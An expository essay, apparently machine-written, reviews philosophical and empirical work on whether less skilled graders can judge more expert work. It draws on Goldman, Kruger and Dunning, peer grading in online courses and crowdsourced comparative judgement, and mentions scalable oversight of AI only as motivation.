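# Can less expert graders reliably assess more expert work?

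## What it means to judge work above your own level

People often have to judge work that they could not have produced. Students mark the essays of better students, jurors decide which of two scientists to believe, and readers rate the accuracy of news on subjects they never studied. More recently, users and paid raters have started scoring the answers of AI models that know more than they do, and developers train the models on those scores. Philosophers and psychologists have both studied whether such judgements track the quality of the work or only something that tends to accompany quality. AI researchers call their version of the problem scalable oversight, which means finding methods that let people, or weaker models, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

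A grader is any person, group or model that judges the quality or correctness of a piece of work, such as a juror or a crowd. The author is the person or model whose work the grader judges. The skill gap is how much better the author is than the grader at the task being graded. It depends on the task, so a chemistry professor who is better than a student at chemistry may be much worse at the violin.

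In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how someone without medical knowledge could tell a true physician from a pretender. Another speaker, Critias, has defined temperance as knowledge about knowledge, a general ability to see who knows things and who does not. Socrates grants that such an ability might exist but argues that it would be useless. A person who had it could perhaps see that the physician knows something. To find out whether that something is medicine, the person would have to ask about health and disease, then judge whether the physician's words are true and actions right. Only someone who knows medicine can judge that, so Socrates concludes that only a physician can recognise a physician, and he extends the point to every other craft.

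The argument leaves out the patient. Someone who knows no medicine can still notice that the fever has gone.

### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other on a matter where the novice has no opinion worth using. Goldman asks whether the novice, while still a novice, can have good reason to trust one over the other. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might make that reliance less blind: the arguments the two experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

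The experts' arguments give a novice limited help. Most of what an expert asserts is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Nor can the novice tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But the novice can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, that is some sign that the first knows more, even if the novice cannot assess any of the answers. Goldman adds that quick and smooth replies may also indicate mastery, but he partly withdraws the suggestion because a witness can be coached to reply that way. Smoothness is a surface cue, a feature that a grader can see without understanding the work.

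Goldman treats credentials as much the same as agreement among experts, since the people who certify an expert do so when the candidate shares their methods and basic beliefs. How much agreement counts as evidence depends on whether the experts reached their views independently. A novice can more easily find out about experts' interests. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder for a novice to detect.

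Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. Novices can sometimes check an expert's past answers even if they could not have worked them out, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and plain to everyone at another. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, the owner of a broken car may not know how to fix it but can tell when it starts. Socrates left out the patient, who can judge a doctor in the same way. Goldman concedes that novices cannot always check track records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right. The paper ends with a "decidedly mixed" verdict.

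Later philosophers have been more skeptical. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that Goldman and his successors had good reason to prefer that novices assess the experts rather than try to settle the question themselves, because training gives the experts too large an advantage. But it doubts that novices can reliably move from doubt to a better justified judgement, and recommends abandoning the problem.

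Goldman's novice is choosing whom to believe, whereas a grader usually has a piece of work to assess. Four of Goldman's five kinds of evidence concern the author or the author's colleagues, and marking an essay by the writer's degrees does not assess the essay itself. When the author is anonymous and there is no outcome to check, the grader has only the work to go on. How well the grader can judge it then depends on how hard the work is to check compared with how hard it is to produce.

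### Is checking easier than producing?

One expectation is that judging work is easier than producing it, often by a wide margin. Solving a sudoku may take an hour, but a child can check the solution by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, however clever the solver was. The extreme case is a mathematical proof written so that a computer can test every step. Similarly, a diner who cannot boil an egg can say that the soup is too salty.

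These two examples work for different reasons. The rules of sudoku are public and complete, so an expert checking a finished grid has no more to go on than a novice. A diner can judge the soup because its quality depends mostly on whether the diner likes it, but that doesn't qualify the diner to judge whether the mushrooms are safe to eat.

The opposite expectation is close to that of Socrates. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that the skills needed to do a thing well are often the same skills needed to recognise when anyone, including oneself, has done it well. In their example, the knowledge of grammar that lets a person write a correct sentence also lets them recognise one, so someone without it can do neither. The paper is famous for finding that students in the bottom quarter of a test believed they were above average, but the part that matters for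 grading is a less famous follow-up.

Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with a part underlined, and the student either accepted the underlined part or picked one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later, they brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. Each received the completed tests of five other students, chosen to reflect the range of scores in the class, and estimated how many questions each had answered correctly. The bottom-quarter students had averaged 9.2 correct answers, compared with a class average of 13.3, so they were mostly grading work better than their own.

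For each grader, Kruger and Dunning correlated the five estimates with the five true scores. (A correlation of 1 means that the estimates rise in exact step with the true scores, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.) The strong students averaged 0.66 and the weak ones 0.37. Over the five papers, the weak students' estimates were off by a total of 17.4 marks and the strong students' by 9.2. After seeing better work, the weak students still believed that they had done well, while the strong students raised their opinion of themselves. With so few graders and only five papers each, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction fits the theory. Kruger and Dunning headed this part of the study "it takes one to know one", which is too strong, since a correlation of 0.37 means that the weak students could still partly tell good papers from bad.

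A simple model helps explain both halves of this. Suppose a grader marks answers correct when they match the grader's own, and mistakes fall at random among the wrong options. A grader who knows 12 of the 20 answers will give a perfect paper 12, because the other eight correct answers look like errors. A paper with 12 right gets about 8. A paper with only 4 right, the average score for blind guessing with five options, gets about 4. The grader ranks the papers correctly but marks the better ones far too low, and the better the paper, the larger the underestimate. The less the grader knows, the more tightly the marks bunch together and the more easily chance upsets their order. Real people are less mechanical than the model, which predicts that Kruger and Dunning's strong students would miss by about 2 marks a paper, close to what happened, but that the weak ones would miss by about 6, when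 they actually missed by 3.5.

David Dunning later found much the same pattern in logic tests. In SmartPlanet's *Q&A* interview, he said that participants saw tests ranging from dreadful to perfect and guessed the scores. They spotted the person who got 4 out of 20 right, but guessed that the person who got all 20 right had scored 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for accurate estimates did not help, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Dunning's explanation, which is also the model's, is that graders take a correct answer for a mistake when it differs from their own. He also said that participants agreed on the worst performers but not on the best. The interview gives no sample sizes, so it is weaker evidence than the grammar study.

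If people misjudge work because they lack knowledge, teaching them should improve their judgment. Kruger and Dunning tested this with 140 students and ten logic puzzles called Wason selection tasks, in which the solver sees four cards and a rule about them and must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. Students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten on average and thought they had solved 5.5. A randomly chosen half of all the students then worked through a short training packet, and all the students marked each of their own original answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students marked an average of 9.3 of the ten correctly, and untrained students 3.5. Because the training was assigned at random, this is good evidence that knowledge makes the difference. The study can't separate the ability to check answers from the ability to produce them, because the packet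 taught a method that works for both. Still, after a few minutes of instruction the bottom quarter made almost no marking errors, which is encouraging for any task with a rule short enough to teach.

Critics have long argued that the Dunning-Kruger effect is a statistical artefact, because people with very low scores can hardly do anything but overestimate themselves. In a talk printed in Patton and Dunning's *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026), Dunning replied that other researchers have applied established corrections for this. The dispute is about self-assessment and has little bearing on grading other people's papers. The talk also reports a newer result. When people judged single scientific statements, those who knew more science were somewhat better at accepting the true ones and much better at rejecting the false ones. This fits a little awkwardly with the interview, in which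 spotting bad work is supposed to be the easy part. Perhaps a single plausible false statement is harder to spot than a paper full of mistakes, which gives the grader many chances to notice one.

### Reliability, validity and the marks of experts

Measuring how well any of these graders did requires a standard to check their grades against, called the criterion. It may be a known right answer, as in the grammar test, a later outcome, or the marks that experts gave to the same work. Validity is how closely grades agree with the criterion. Reliability is how closely graders agree with one another, or how closely one grader's marks agree from one day to another. Grades can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read five kilos too heavy.

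Known answers are the best criterion for testing graders, but essays and surgical operations don't have them. Outcomes arrive late and depend partly on luck. So most studies of weak graders use expert judgments as the criterion, and experts disagree. In another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and their ratings were compared with those of professional comedians. Eight comedians sent in ratings, and the reliability of their combined score was 0.72. One comedian's ratings did not correlate with the others', and when Kruger and Dunning excluded them, reliability rose to 0.76. Excluding them was reasonable, but the increase in reliability is not evidence that this comedian had a worse sense of humour than the others.

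Disagreement among experts limits the validity that any grader can show. If the experts' differences are random, the highest possible correlation with their combined score is the square root of that score's reliability. For the comedians, this maximum is about 0.87, so even a perfect judge of jokes would appear slightly inaccurate.

Errors that the experts share do more damage, because they can make a bad grader look good. A student who shares the professors' bias toward long sentences will agree with them more than a student who judges the argument. A grader who is ahead of the experts will also look wrong. Dunning's favourite example is Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which flopped and got very mixed reviews in 1958. Decades later, it took first place in the British Film Institute's poll. A viewer who called it a masterpiece when it came out would have scored poorly against the critics of the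 time.

### What adding more graders does

If one weak grader is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to average several. Charles Spearman and William Brown each worked out in 1910 how much this helps. If r is the reliability of a single grader, measured as the correlation between two of them, the reliability of the average of k graders is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is one third, ten graders together have a reliability of 0.83. The formula can also be used to estimate r from a panel's reliability. For the seven comedians, a reliability of 0.76 implies that the judgments of any two correlated at only about 0.31 on average, so the panel's respectable reliability was mostly due to its size.

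The formula describes agreement among graders and has no term for the true quality of the work. To see what this can hide, suppose each grade is the sum of three parts. The first is the work's true quality, which has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 across pieces. The second is shared error, which pushes all the graders in the same direction, perhaps because they all overrate confident writing, and has a variance of 0.5. The third is private noise, which differs for each grader and has a variance of 3.

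A single grader's marks then have a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5, and their correlation with true quality is 1/√4.5, or 0.47. Averaging ten graders' marks cuts the variance from private noise from 3 to 0.3 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the correlation rises to 1/√1.8, or 0.75. As more graders are added, the private noise approaches zero and the correlation approaches 1/√1.5, or 0.82. Reliability includes agreement due to shared error, so it rises from 1.5/4.5, or 0.33, for one grader towards 1.

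| Graders averaged | Reliability | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.82 |

In this example, the average score of a hundred graders is almost perfectly reliable but hardly more accurate than the average of ten. A single expert whose errors had a variance below 0.5 would be more accurate than the group's average, however large the group. Suppose the shared error variance of 0.5 were instead part of each grader's private noise. Each grader's scores would still have a correlation of 0.47 with quality, but the graders' errors would be independent. The reliability of ten graders would fall to 0.74, while the correlation of their average with quality would rise to 0.86. Someone who chose between the two groups by reliability alone would therefore pick the less accurate one.

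Shared error is a particular worry when the graders are weak, because weak performers often follow a wrong rule consistently. Dunning's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a later review, gives the example of pupils who answer 24 when asked for 33 − 17 because they subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Graders who all followed this rule would unanimously mark 24 as right and 16 as wrong. Following a wrong rule also doesn't feel like guessing. When Dunning and a colleague reanalyzed the data from the card puzzles, they found 36 students who had used a single method throughout, of whom 28 got every puzzle right and eight got every puzzle wrong. The 28 believed on average that they had solved 8.9 of the ten puzzles, and the eight believed they had solved 8.3.

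The matching result for yes-or-no judgements is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters err independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with eleven voters and 98% of the time with 101. When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

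People can be more likely to be wrong than right when a plausible wrong answer comes easily to mind. Dunning asked Americans in which season the earth is closest to the sun. They were about 80% sure of their answers, but only 15% were right. The correct answer is winter, and most people say summer. A majority vote in this population would therefore favour the wrong answer, and adding voters would make that result more likely. In *On Identifying Human Capital*, Dunning (2015) similarly warns organisations against relying on the wisdom of crowds when too few people can identify the best idea.

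The theorem's other condition, independence, raises Goldman's question again of how much weight to give agreement among experts. If an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, hearing the endorsement should multiply the novice's odds on the claim by 80/20, or four. A second expert of the same quality who reached the view separately multiplies the odds by four again, for a total of sixteen. A disciple who repeats whatever the first expert says adds nothing, because he would agree whether the claim was true or false. Likewise, eleven voters who all copy the same neighbour are right exactly as often as the neighbour is. Goldman shows that even someone who goes along with the first expert only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same for true claims and false ones. The second person adds weight only if they are more likely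 to agree when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong. They can do this without being fully independent. For example, a colleague who hears the first expert's reasons, looks for flaws in them and then agrees does add some weight.

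## Students grading each other's coursework

Peer grading is easy to check because a teacher can mark the same work. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have compared students' marks with teachers'. Falchikov and Goldfinch (2000) pooled 48 studies of college courses and found an average correlation of 0.69. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Peer assessment in the digital age*, covered studies published since 1999 and found 0.63. Sanchez and colleagues (2017) found 0.68 for school pupils.

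Those correlations leave a lot of room for error in any one student's mark. Suppose a teacher's marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two thirds of the class fall within 10 points of the average. Someone who guessed the average for every student would typically be wrong by 10 points. With a correlation of 0.69, the best guess from the peer marks would still typically be wrong by 10 × √(1 − 0.69²), or about 7 points. If the marks follow a bell curve, peers and teacher would put two randomly chosen students in the same order about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is accurate enough to tell who is near the top or bottom of a class, but not to assign each student a letter grade.

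Correlation can also be high when graders are too generous, because adding five points to every mark doesn't change it. In *How Accurate Is Peer Grading?*, Freeman and Parks (2010) studied an introductory biology course in which students graded each other's weekly practice exams, using model answers and a rubric (a written guide to what earns each mark). Parks then marked 490 of the exams without seeing the students' marks. The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.61, but the students' average was 6.76 out of 10, about 25% higher than Parks's 5.43. But Freeman and Parks cite one study in which medical students marked written work more harshly than expert tutors did, and another in which dental students' marks for tooth extractions matched the professionals'.

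Agreement with teachers also depends on how the grading works. *Peer-assessment in higher education* (Ashenafi, 2015) summarises the conditions that Falchikov and Goldfinch identified. Students agreed more closely with teachers when they made one overall judgement using clear criteria than when they marked many separate aspects. Agreement was also closer on academic work than on professional practice, and when students understood the criteria well and had helped to write them. Li and colleagues likewise found higher correlations when graders had helped to develop the criteria, and when they wrote comments as well as giving scores.

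Li and colleagues also found higher agreement when the grading was not anonymous, which is surprising, since anonymity should make it harder to favour friends. One possible reason is that classmates and teachers both know who the good students are, and if both let that opinion affect their marks, they will agree more without judging the work any better. But all these comparisons are between studies that differed in many other ways, so they are only suggestive. So is the oddest result in Falchikov and Goldfinch, that having more peers grade each piece seemed to lower agreement with teachers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, more graders should make the average more reliable. The best way to test this is to vary the number of graders while keeping the work the same, which needs a very large class.

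### Five graders each in a class of thousands

In 2012, Stanford University staff put an introductory course on human-computer interaction online for anyone to take. Over two runs, 5,876 students submitted at least one of its five assignments on designing a website and took part in the grading. *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues, 2013) describes how they graded each other's work. For each assignment, students first practised on submissions that staff had already graded, and saw the staff's grade and reasons after each attempt. They moved on once their grade came close to the staff's, or after five attempts. They then used a rubric to grade five classmates' submissions, without knowing that staff had also graded one of them. A submission's grade was the median of its peer grades.

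In Kulkarni and colleagues' study, the correlation between students' grades and staff grades was 0.73. In the first run, 57% of the median student grades were within 10% of the staff grade. In the second, after the teachers had rewritten the rubrics, 65.5% were. The researchers also report an average absolute difference of only 3%, but this can't be right, because more than a third of the grades were off by over 10%, and those errors alone would push the average above 3%. The figure is probably an average in which overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The researchers considered the grades good enough for a pass/fail course but not for letter grades, since about 40% of assignments were a full letter away from the staff's grade.

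Kulkarni and colleagues could simulate panels of different sizes because a median of 160 students had graded each staff-marked submission. One grader came within 10% of the staff grade 41% of the time. Panels of five did so 60% of the time, panels of eleven 64%, and panels of 101 only about 68%. More graders help, contrary to the hint in the older meta-analysis, but most of the benefit comes from the first five. Averaging 101 grades removes almost all of the graders' independent errors, so the remaining disagreement must come from errors or standards that the students share, or from the staff.

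The staff also disagreed among themselves. In a third run, three staff members graded each of 50 submissions, and all three came within 10% of the final grade on only 42% of them. Peers did so on 17%, but each submission had at least four peer graders, which made full agreement less likely. The questions on which students disagreed most were also the ones on which staff disagreed most, with a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the questions and rubrics rather than from the students' lack of skill. The teachers replaced confusing words, such as "interesting" and "shoddy", with more specific ones and split up questions that required two judgements at once. The typical error fell from 12.4% to 9.9% between the two runs, though the students were also different.

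A controlled experiment with 756 students gives firmer evidence that graders can improve. Some students learned whether they had graded the previous assignment's staff-marked submission too high, too low or about right, while others got no feedback. Grading error on the next assignment was 6.8% for students who got feedback and 7.7% for those who didn't.

### Correcting for harsh and lenient graders

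A median reduces the influence of one extreme grade, but it makes no allowance for graders who are harsh on everybody. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, used 63,199 peer grades from the same course to estimate each grader's habits and correct for them. (A MOOC is a massive open online course.) Their basic model treats every grade as a sum:

observed grade = true score + grader's bias + noise

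The bias is the number of points a grader tends to add to or take off any piece of work. The noise averages zero, but its size depends on the grader, so a careless grader's marks scatter more widely around the true score than a careful grader's, even after the bias is removed. Only the observed grades are known, and everything else has to be inferred by comparing the grades different people gave the same work.

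For a small example, suppose Ada, Ben and Cal each grade two of three essays, and ignore the noise for now.

| Essay | Ada | Ben | Cal | Average | Score with biases removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 70 | – | 75 | 70 |
| Q | – | 80 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| R | 70 | – | 50 | 60 | 60 |

P and Q have the same average grade. Ada gave P 10 points more than Ben did, Ben gave Q 10 points more than Cal did, and Ada gave R 20 points more than Cal did. These differences would fit if Ada adds 10 points to every grade, Ben adds none and Cal takes off 10. With those biases removed, the two graders of each essay agree exactly, and Q is 10 points better than P.

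Real grades contain noise, so the differences never fit together so neatly, and a computer has to refine its estimates in rounds. In the example, it would start with the average grades and find that Ada is typically 7.5 points above them and Cal 7.5 below. Subtracting these biases from the grades gives better estimates of the scores, 71.25 for P and 78.75 for Q. Those scores give a better estimate of Ada's bias, 9.4, and the process repeats until the numbers settle. Piech and colleagues used more elaborate versions of this procedure. Since most students had graded only four or five pieces per assignment, their model also assumed that large biases are rare, which keeps a few grades from shifting a bias estimate too far. The model gives more weight to consistent graders. If one grader's noise is typically 5 points and another's 10, the first grader's mark counts four times as much.

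The correction reduced the typical error (the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses). In the first run of the course, it fell from 7.95 points out of 100 with the median of four grades to 5.30 with the best model, and in the second run it fell from 6.43 to 4.73. The share of grades within 10 points of the target rose from 81% to 95% in the first run and from 88% to 97% in the second. About 95% of the improvement came from removing bias. Estimating how noisy each grader was added almost nothing, because a handful of grades is too few to tell whether a grader is careless or just unlucky.

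However, Piech and colleagues took a submission's true score to be the average grade from all the students who had graded it, not the staff's grade. They thought that differences between staff and students mostly came from ambiguous rubrics, and some probably did. But this choice counts any error that the students shared as part of the true score. The model can't detect shared errors either, since it assumes that biases average out to zero across graders. If Ada, Ben and Cal had each given 5 points more, the essays would come out at 75, 85 and 65, and no one could detect the mistake from the grades alone.

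The two papers together show roughly how much this matters. In the first run, the median of a few peer grades came within 10 points of the student consensus 81% of the time, but within 10% of the staff grade only 57% of the time. Part of that gap comes from inconsistent grading by staff. Whatever its source, a correction learned from the students' grades alone cannot close the gap.

Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015), in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, tested the same kind of correction against teaching assistants' marks, and none of their models did better than the plain average of the peer grades. Even using some of the assistants' marks to measure the students' biases did not help. The 219 computer science students at the University of Hamburg solved 19 exercises in small groups, and each student then graded other groups' solutions with a sample solution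 and marking criteria. The teaching assistants marked everything as well. Each submission typically got about six peer grades, and each student gave about 57 over the semester, counting grades for their own work, so the researchers had far more data on each grader than Piech and colleagues had for a single assignment.

The models worked well on artificial data, so the programs were not at fault, but the students' errors were of a different kind. Quite a few solutions got zero from the teaching assistants and moderate to high marks from the students, typically because many of the graders had missed the same mistake. Correcting for harshness cannot fix that, because six full marks for a wrong proof look the same as six full marks for a correct one. Sajjadi and colleagues suspect that peer grading works better where graders differ in taste than where they differ in understanding, which may be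 why the design course gave better results.

### When a weak student grades a strong one

Most classmates have similar skill, so an average correlation is little help in judging how well students grade when the skill gap is large. Piech and colleagues split their results by the grader's own homework grade. Better students were generally more reliable graders, although the very best were slightly less accurate than those just below them. These differences were too small to be of much practical use. When the model gave more weight to graders with higher marks, its typical error in the first run fell only from 5.40 points to 5.30.

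In Hamburg, too, students who did well in the final exam graded more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.28, so exam results accounted for about 8% of the variation in accuracy. Weighting graders by their exam results did not significantly improve on the plain average. These results may understate the importance of skill, because one exam is a noisy measure of it and students on the same course differ less than students and professors do. The sample solution must also have helped the weaker graders. Without such help, the weak students in Kruger and Dunning's grammar study did much worse than the strong ones.

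The Hamburg students with better exam results also tended to give lower marks. Sajjadi and colleagues think this was mostly because these students found more of the mistakes, not because they were harsher. A program that raised the marks they gave to match everyone else's would discard the most useful information it had.

Piech and colleagues also found that students graded most fairly when the author's level was close to their own. The best students marked the worst submissions too low, and the worst students marked the best submissions too high. The second result is the opposite of what happens when graders treat their own answers as the key, as in the grammar test. The difference may be because a design assignment has no single right answer to compare with one's own, and because weak students in this course were lenient in general. But here too, "too high" means higher than the model's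 estimate from other students' grades, so the result does not show how weak graders compare with experts.

Across all graders, marks did flatten at the top. Students gave strong submissions less than the consensus and weak submissions more. Judging by the Hamburg data, part of the reason is that a perfect solution can't get more than full marks, so any grading error must lower its grade. If each grader recognises a perfect solution 80% of the time, all six will do so only 26% of the time, and otherwise the average falls short. Sajjadi and colleagues saw many solutions that got full marks from the assistants and slightly less from the students. The best students lose a few points to this kind of flattening, but it doesn't mean that their classmates can't recognise good work. In the design course, the best and worst submissions were the easiest to grade, and those somewhat below average were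 the hardest.

Harder questions are a more serious problem. Freeman and Parks sorted their biology questions by whether they tested recall and routine methods or required students to analyse something new. Student graders gave 0.15 points too many on the routine questions, which were worth two points each, and 0.31 too many on those requiring analysis. One question concerned a fly species that is splitting in two, with one group mating on apples and the other on hawthorns, and asked students to explain why this matters for the origin of species. The rubric gave two points for a clear argument that the two groups no longer exchange genes, and one point if the logic was "missing or muddy". A grader with the model answer can check for the right words, but needs some understanding of the biology to recognise muddy logic.

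Working in groups might help, since one member may spot what the others miss. Freeman and Parks had some students take and grade the exams in groups of four, each with one strong student, two average ones and one weak one. The groups were also too generous, by 0.76 and 1.38 points on the two exams compared, versus 0.89 and 1.81 for students working alone. Neither difference between groups and individuals was statistically significant, but with only 43 group papers per exam, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

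In Biton's *Predictive power of peer assessment* (2025), about 60 students on a pre-university mathematics course at the Technion in Israel first tried a problem alone. In groups of two or three, they then chose and weighted their own criteria for a good solution and marked three classmates' solutions. On four problems, the marks had correlations of between 0.34 and 0.61 with the teacher-given grades and final mathematics scores of the students who wrote the solutions. Biton argues that letting students set their own criteria does not make their marks less reliable and may make them more so. But no group used a teacher's rubric for comparison, and the correlations are with results for the whole course rather than a teacher's marks for the same solutions. The highest correlation comes from only 25 students, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

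The study's trial runs are more relevant to the skill gap. When Biton asked students to grade a partner's solution on their own, those who had failed to solve the problem declined because they felt unable to assess a solution they could not find themselves. In groups, such students asked questions, took positions on whether a solution was valid and argued about the grade.

Biton (2025), in *Learning mathematics through peer assessment*, follows one pair of graders through a calculus problem. The pair are an illustration and may not be typical. One had got the integral wrong and the other had no solution. They gave 90 marks out of 100 to a classmate who had never carried out the integral, the same step the stronger grader had got wrong. Then they came to a solution better than either could have written. The weaker grader asked, "How can we assess something which we don't know how to solve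 ourselves?" She suggested full marks because the solution looked good and reached an answer. Non-experts also mentioned such surface cues in Loughborough University's *peer assessment of conceptual understanding of mathematics* (2012), a trial of comparative judgement, in which graders repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work. But Biton's stronger grader kept reading. After a few seconds of silence she saw how the substitution worked, and explained it to her partner step by step.

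## Untrained people scoring essays, mathematics and poems

Researchers have given essays, mathematics answers and poems to people with no training in the subject or in marking, and compared their judgements with those of experts. Many of these studies use comparative judgement, in which graders repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work.

### Turning choices into scores

A computer converts the choices into a score for each piece, usually with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If essay A has the score a and essay B has the score b, the probability that a grader prefers A is

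P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores matters. Essays with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%.

Graders don't have to compare every possible pair of essays, because scores fitted to some pairs can be used to predict the results for others. Suppose 30 graders compare essays A and B, and 20 prefer A. Another 30 compare B and C, and 20 prefer B. The odds are 2 to 1 both times, and scores of 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C fit both results. With those scores, graders should prefer A to C by 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two.

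Now suppose 30 more graders compare A with C, and only 15 prefer A. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, so the computer finds the scores that make the whole set of choices most likely. These are 0.225 for A, 0 for B and −0.225 for C, which give A a 61% chance of beating C.

A harsh grader and a lenient one make the same choice if they agree on which essay is better, so there is no need to estimate their biases as Piech and colleagues did. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) found little evidence in the assessment literature for another argument for the method, that people are naturally better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time. Researchers often quote the psychologist Donald Laming's claim that all judgements are comparisons, but rarely mention that he also called these judgements "little better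 than ordinal", meaning that people can put things in order and not much more.

Kelly and colleagues also question whether the combined choices of many graders must be valid. They cite a study in which students and teachers compared the same pieces of work about a chemistry experiment. The students' scores had a reliability of 0.893 and the teachers' 0.874, but the students prioritized recalling facts and the teachers prioritized scientific explanation. As with shared error in marks, the reliability figures alone do not show this difference.

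### Why one crowd agreed with experts and another didn't

*Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings* (Crossley, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' and online workers' ratings of 400 essays. The experts scored the essays with a rubric, and the workers chose the better essay in each pair. Although 92% of the workers' ratings were reliable enough to use, their correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.397. The workers and the experts would put two randomly chosen essays in the same order about 63% of the time, by the calculation used earlier for peer marks.

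A smaller study had a much better result. In *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts*, Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot (2025) recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The graders compared pairs of essays from a set of 50 written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and chose the essay in each pair by "the more advanced speaker of English". Linguists had judged the same essays in an earlier study. More than half of the linguists had training in assessing writing, compared with 7.5% of the Prolific graders.

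The 37 crowd workers whose choices counted made 370 comparisons. Their reliability was 0.944, compared with 0.937 for the linguists, and the two groups' rankings correlated at 0.90. An essay's position differed by five places on average between the rankings, whereas two random orderings of 50 essays would differ by about 17.

The gap between 0.397 and 0.90 is partly due to the choice of criterion. Thwaites and colleagues got the higher figure by comparing the crowd with linguists who had done the same task, while Crossley and colleagues compared the crowd with rubric scores. The TOEFL essays also had rubric grades of low, medium or high, which explained 53% of the variation in the crowd's ranking (a correlation of about 0.73) and 50% in the linguists'. It is therefore fairer to compare 0.397 with 0.73. The crowd and the linguists also both disagreed strongly with the rubric grade on the same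 two essays, so lack of training doesn't explain all of the crowd's disagreements with the rubric.

The range of quality probably matters more. The TOEFL essays ran from beginner to advanced, so many pairs must have been easy to judge. If the crowd's errors had stayed the same size but the essays' quality had varied only 40% as widely, the correlation would, by the usual calculation, have fallen from 0.73 to 0.39. A narrower range could therefore explain the whole gap, although this doesn't prove that it did. Thwaites and colleagues found that judging was significantly harder when the essays were closer in proficiency, and that crowds then needed more comparisons to reach satisfactory validity.

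The two crowds also judged different things. A native speaker can often hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to name the rule, which helps more in deciding who speaks better English than in deciding whose argument is better. Length and topic may also matter. Graders comparing long texts have to remember the first while reading the second, and Kelly and colleagues cite a warning that they may fall back on a private standard instead of comparing the two. Comparison is even harder when the essays are on different topics.

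### Calculus answers judged by people who had never studied calculus

Native speakers know a lot about English, even if they have never marked an essay. *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (Jones and Alcock, 2014) used graders with a much larger skill gap. First-year mathematics students at Loughborough University had 15 minutes and one side of paper to describe the properties of an unusual function of x and y. The function equals 0 when x is negative. Otherwise, it equals x² if y is zero or more and −x if y is negative. At x = 2, for example, its value jumps from −2 to 4 as y rises to zero, so the function is not continuous there.

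Three groups then judged which answer in each pair showed better conceptual understanding. The first was experts, made up of mathematics lecturers and postgraduates, and the second was the students themselves. The third was nine social science postgraduates who had not studied mathematics beyond school and had never taken calculus. Jones and Alcock split the expert and student groups in half and used 1,217 choices from each half and from the social science postgraduates.

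| Graders | Internal reliability | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (two halves) | 0.93 and 0.89 | 0.86 (between the halves) |
| Students (two halves) | 0.73 and 0.86 | 0.77 (both halves combined) |
| Outsiders | 0.97 | 0.64 |

Without a rubric, the students did slightly better than the average of 0.69 in studies of peer marking. The outsiders were the most consistent group and the least accurate, but their 0.64 was much higher than Jones and Alcock expected from people who could not follow the mathematics.

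In interviews, the outsiders explained their choices entirely by presentation. One preferred an answer because it used diagrams more clearly, but admitted, "I don't really understand the maths of it". To test whether length was also a cue, Jones and Alcock used the file size of each scanned answer as a rough measure of its length. File size had a correlation of 0.45 with both the experts' scores and the outsiders' scores. If length were the only link between the two sets of scores, their correlation would be about 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.20. The actual correlation was higher, so unless file size is a very poor measure of length, the outsiders must also have used other cues, such as layout and clear diagrams.

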